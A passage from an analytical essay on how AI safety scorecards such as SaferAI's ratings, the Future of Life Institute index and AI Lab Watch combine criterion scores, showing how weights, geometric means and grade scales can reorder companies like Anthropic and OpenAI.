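| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | −6 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | −7 |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | +3 |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | +14 |

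With equal weights, Anthropic wins by one point. It owes this to governance, because on the other three dimensions together it trails by 10 points, an average of 3.3. If governance has a weight of g and the others share the rest equally, the two companies tie when

14 × g = 3.33 × (1 − g)

which gives g = 0.19. OpenAI therefore comes first whenever governance counts for less than about 19%.

| Weight on governance | Weight on each other dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI |
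|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| 19% | 27% | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| 25% | 25% | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 37.2 | 33.6 |

A grader could reasonably give governance 40%, because a company with nobody to enforce its rules may ignore them. Another could reasonably give it 10%, because committees reduce risk only by making the other three tasks go better, so their benefits should show up in the scores for those tasks. SaferAI's equal weights are a reasonable compromise, but no evidence shows that 25% is more accurate than 15%.

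OpenAI would also lead if risk identification counted for more than about 36% or risk analysis for more than about 34%, with the remaining weight again split equally among the other three. If all possible combinations of the four weights are counted equally, Anthropic comes first in about 57% of them, though many of those combinations are too lopsided for anyone to defend.

Weights within a dimension can matter just as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet that used SaferAI's criteria, gave advisory and challenge functions 20% of the governance score, and having an executive risk officer 17% of that. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion and OpenAI scored zero. If SaferAI still uses those weights, this one criterion adds

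0.25 × 0.20 × 0.17 × 75 = 0.64 points

to Anthropic's lead, so nearly two thirds of the lead comes from the job description of one official.

A different reading of the same text could also reverse the order. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a similar sheet on risk identification, with 28% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI. By March 2026 SaferAI's scores were 26% and 32%, although the frameworks it graded dated from May 2025 for Anthropic and April 2025 for OpenAI, before the July scores were published. The graders had probably reassessed the documents or changed how they applied the criteria. OpenAI's five-point rise on this dimension adds 1.25 points to its overall score, which is more than Anthropic's overall lead.

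The index's first place is much firmer and hardly depends on the decision to weight the domains equally. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, and in the sixth, risk assessment, both it and OpenAI have a C-plus. Even if OpenAI's lead there is as large as a shared C-plus allows, risk assessment would have to count for more than half of the total for OpenAI to come first overall. The result still depends on the reviewers and their evidence.

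### Rankings that no weights can change

Some of SaferAI's results are equally firm. OpenAI scores higher than Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI on all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put it below any of them. Decision theorists call this dominance, and a grader who reports it has to defend only the scores, not a choice of weights.

Meta scores higher than Anthropic only on risk analysis, where it leads by six points. It would overtake Anthropic overall only if risk analysis made up more than about three quarters of the total, a weighting few people would defend. It is safe to say that SaferAI rates Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks well above those of the other three companies, but not which of the two is better or whether Meta's is better than Google DeepMind's.

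AI Lab Watch's top three are similarly stable. With equal weights instead of the published ones, Anthropic would fall from 27% to about 26%, Google DeepMind from 21% to 20% and OpenAI from 17% to 15%. Meta and xAI would tie at just over 4%. Meta gets nearly all its points for research and xAI nearly all its points for sharing information about risks, so their order depends on which of the two gets more weight.

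### Averaging or multiplying

Every scheme that publishes an overall score calculates it by averaging, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. A company that scores 80% for finding risks and 20% for treating them averages 50%, the same as a company that scores 50% for both.

A geometric mean treats the two companies differently. To calculate it for two scores, a grader multiplies them and takes the square root. The even company still gets 50%, but the uneven one gets √(80 × 20) = 40%. With four scores, the grader takes the fourth root of the product:

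Anthropic: (26 × 21 × 41 × 49)^¼ = 32.4

OpenAI: (32 × 28 × 38 × 35)^¼ = 33.0

OpenAI now comes first, although every dimension still counts equally. Its scores range only from 28% to 38%, while Anthropic's range from 21% to 49%. When scores are multiplied together, the same percentage increase in any of them has the same effect on the result. Raising Anthropic's risk analysis score by a third, from 21% to 28%, would therefore help as much as raising its governance score from 49% to about 65%.

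For SaferAI's twelve companies, the choice of mean mostly affects the order of companies ranked next to each other. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, two pairs swap places. Amazon passes Microsoft, which scores only 7% on risk identification, and NVIDIA passes xAI. xAI's score falls the most, from 16% to about 14%, because it scores 5% on risk treatment. The other six companies keep their positions.

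There is a good argument for penalising uneven scores. A company can't treat a risk it hasn't found, or tell how strong its safeguards need to be without working out how large the risk is. Extra marks for safeguards are therefore worth less when the earlier steps are weak. The argument applies less well to governance, since a company with no risk committee may still have filters that work.

Multiplication is also very sensitive to low scores, where graders may be least reliable. If a grader raises a score from 5% to 10% because of one vague sentence, the product doubles. Any zero makes the product zero. All twelve companies score zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so multiplying the scores on SaferAI's 65 criteria would give every company zero. Multiplying AI Lab Watch's seven category scores would leave only Anthropic and Google DeepMind above zero.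 OpenAI, which scores 32% on risk assessment, would tie with DeepSeek, which scores 0% on it.

A compromise is to average the detailed criteria within each dimension and multiply only the dimensions, as in the calculation above. A grader could instead average everything but set minimum standards, such as no B overall for a company with an F for its safeguards. Readers would find this rule easier to understand than a fourth root, and they could argue about where the minimum should be.

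### The formula that Alaga and colleagues suggest

The rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI has no weights, but Alaga and colleagues suggest in a footnote how someone could calculate an overall grade:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

They want a formula that can put more weight on some things and discourage low scores. They say a framework would not be praiseworthy if it got an F for credibility and robustness, the two criteria of effectiveness, and an A for the other five criteria. But if an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, as in the index, that framework averages 20/7 = 2.86, which is a B-minus. Multiplying the category scores gives it zero, so the formula does discourage low scores.

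It doesn't achieve the first. The three weights are constants, so they multiply every company's score by the same amount and can't change any ranking. Suppose framework X scores 0.8 for effectiveness, 0.5 for adherence and 0.5 for assurance, and framework Y scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. With no weights, the products are

X: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

Y: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

If a grader cares most about effectiveness and gives it a weight of 3, the results are 0.60 and 0.72. Y still leads by 20%, as it would with a weight of 3,000.

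To make effectiveness count for more in a product, the grader has to use exponents:

effectiveness^a × adherence^b × assurance^c

With a = 2 and the other exponents at 1, X gets 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16 and Y gets 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12, so X now leads. Doubling the effectiveness score quadruples the result, while doubling either of the other scores only doubles it. If the exponents add to 1, the result is a weighted geometric mean, which stays on the same scale as the original scores.

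When grades are multiplied, the ranking can also depend on how the letters are converted to numbers. The rubric has six grades, which a grader could reasonably number from 0 to 5 or from 1 to 6. Suppose one framework gets an A and an F in two categories, and another gets an E in both. On the first scale, the products are 5 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the framework with two Es ranks higher. On the second, they are 6 × 1 = 6 and 2 × 2 = 4, so it ranks lower. Averaging would give the same order on both scales, because adding 1 to every grade raises every average by 1.

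It is also doubtful whether assurance belongs in the product, since it concerns what outsiders can know rather than how much risk a plan removes. A company that followed an excellent plan but got an F for assurance could score zero, the same as a company with no safeguards. A grader could instead multiply only effectiveness and adherence, and report assurance separately to show how confident readers can be in the result.

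### Should graders publish one number?

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, and suggest a formula only because readers may average the grades themselves. If the grades are going to be combined, it is better for the grader to do it openly, with carefully chosen weights.

A single number is also easy to report. Axios began its report on the Summer 2026 index with companies' weakened commitments, then gave the leading companies' overall grades and the changes in rank. Far fewer people will read 780 separate scores and the reasons for them, and a company's board may worry more about a headline than about an unfamiliar criterion. Stelling and colleagues also want numbers so that outsiders can track whether companies improve.

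However, a score can mislead people about what a grader has measured. xAI has a safety framework, for which it got a D, and Z.ai has none. But xAI got an F overall and Z.ai got a D-minus, mostly because xAI did worse on current harms. Someone who used the overall grades to compare the companies on safety frameworks would wrongly rank Z.ai above xAI.

The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables but C-plus in one passage of the text. The company's score fell just short of a C-plus. The slip is harmless, but the same tables mark a drop from C-plus to C as a decline.

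When Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch's new scorecard, a commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair, because nobody can say how much safer a company scoring 37% is than one scoring 27%. Another commenter, Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, defended the numbers as a way to organise a huge amount of prose. He said they help readers find the interesting parts, which are usually where companies differ most or where scores are unusually high or low.

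This defence works better for the category scores than for the total. A reader who sees that Anthropic has 49% for governance and 21% for risk analysis knows where to look next, but can't tell that from the overall 34%. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman writes that he endorses "the words more than the numbers".

Graders who want a headline could use bands instead of ranks. SaferAI could put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top band and G42, Meta and Google DeepMind in the next, and say that the order within each band depends on the weights. Some company will always be just below the edge of a band, but graders could draw the edges where the gaps are large, such as the nine points between OpenAI and G42.

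Graders can also let readers choose the weights. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their 2023 review as an open spreadsheet in which anyone could enter different scores and see how the totals changed. A version with adjustable weights would quickly show readers that the order of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on how much governance counts. OpenAI could also pick weights that put it first and advertise the result. A grader can limit this by choosing the default weights before scoring anyone and by publishing the range of weights over which each company keeps its place.
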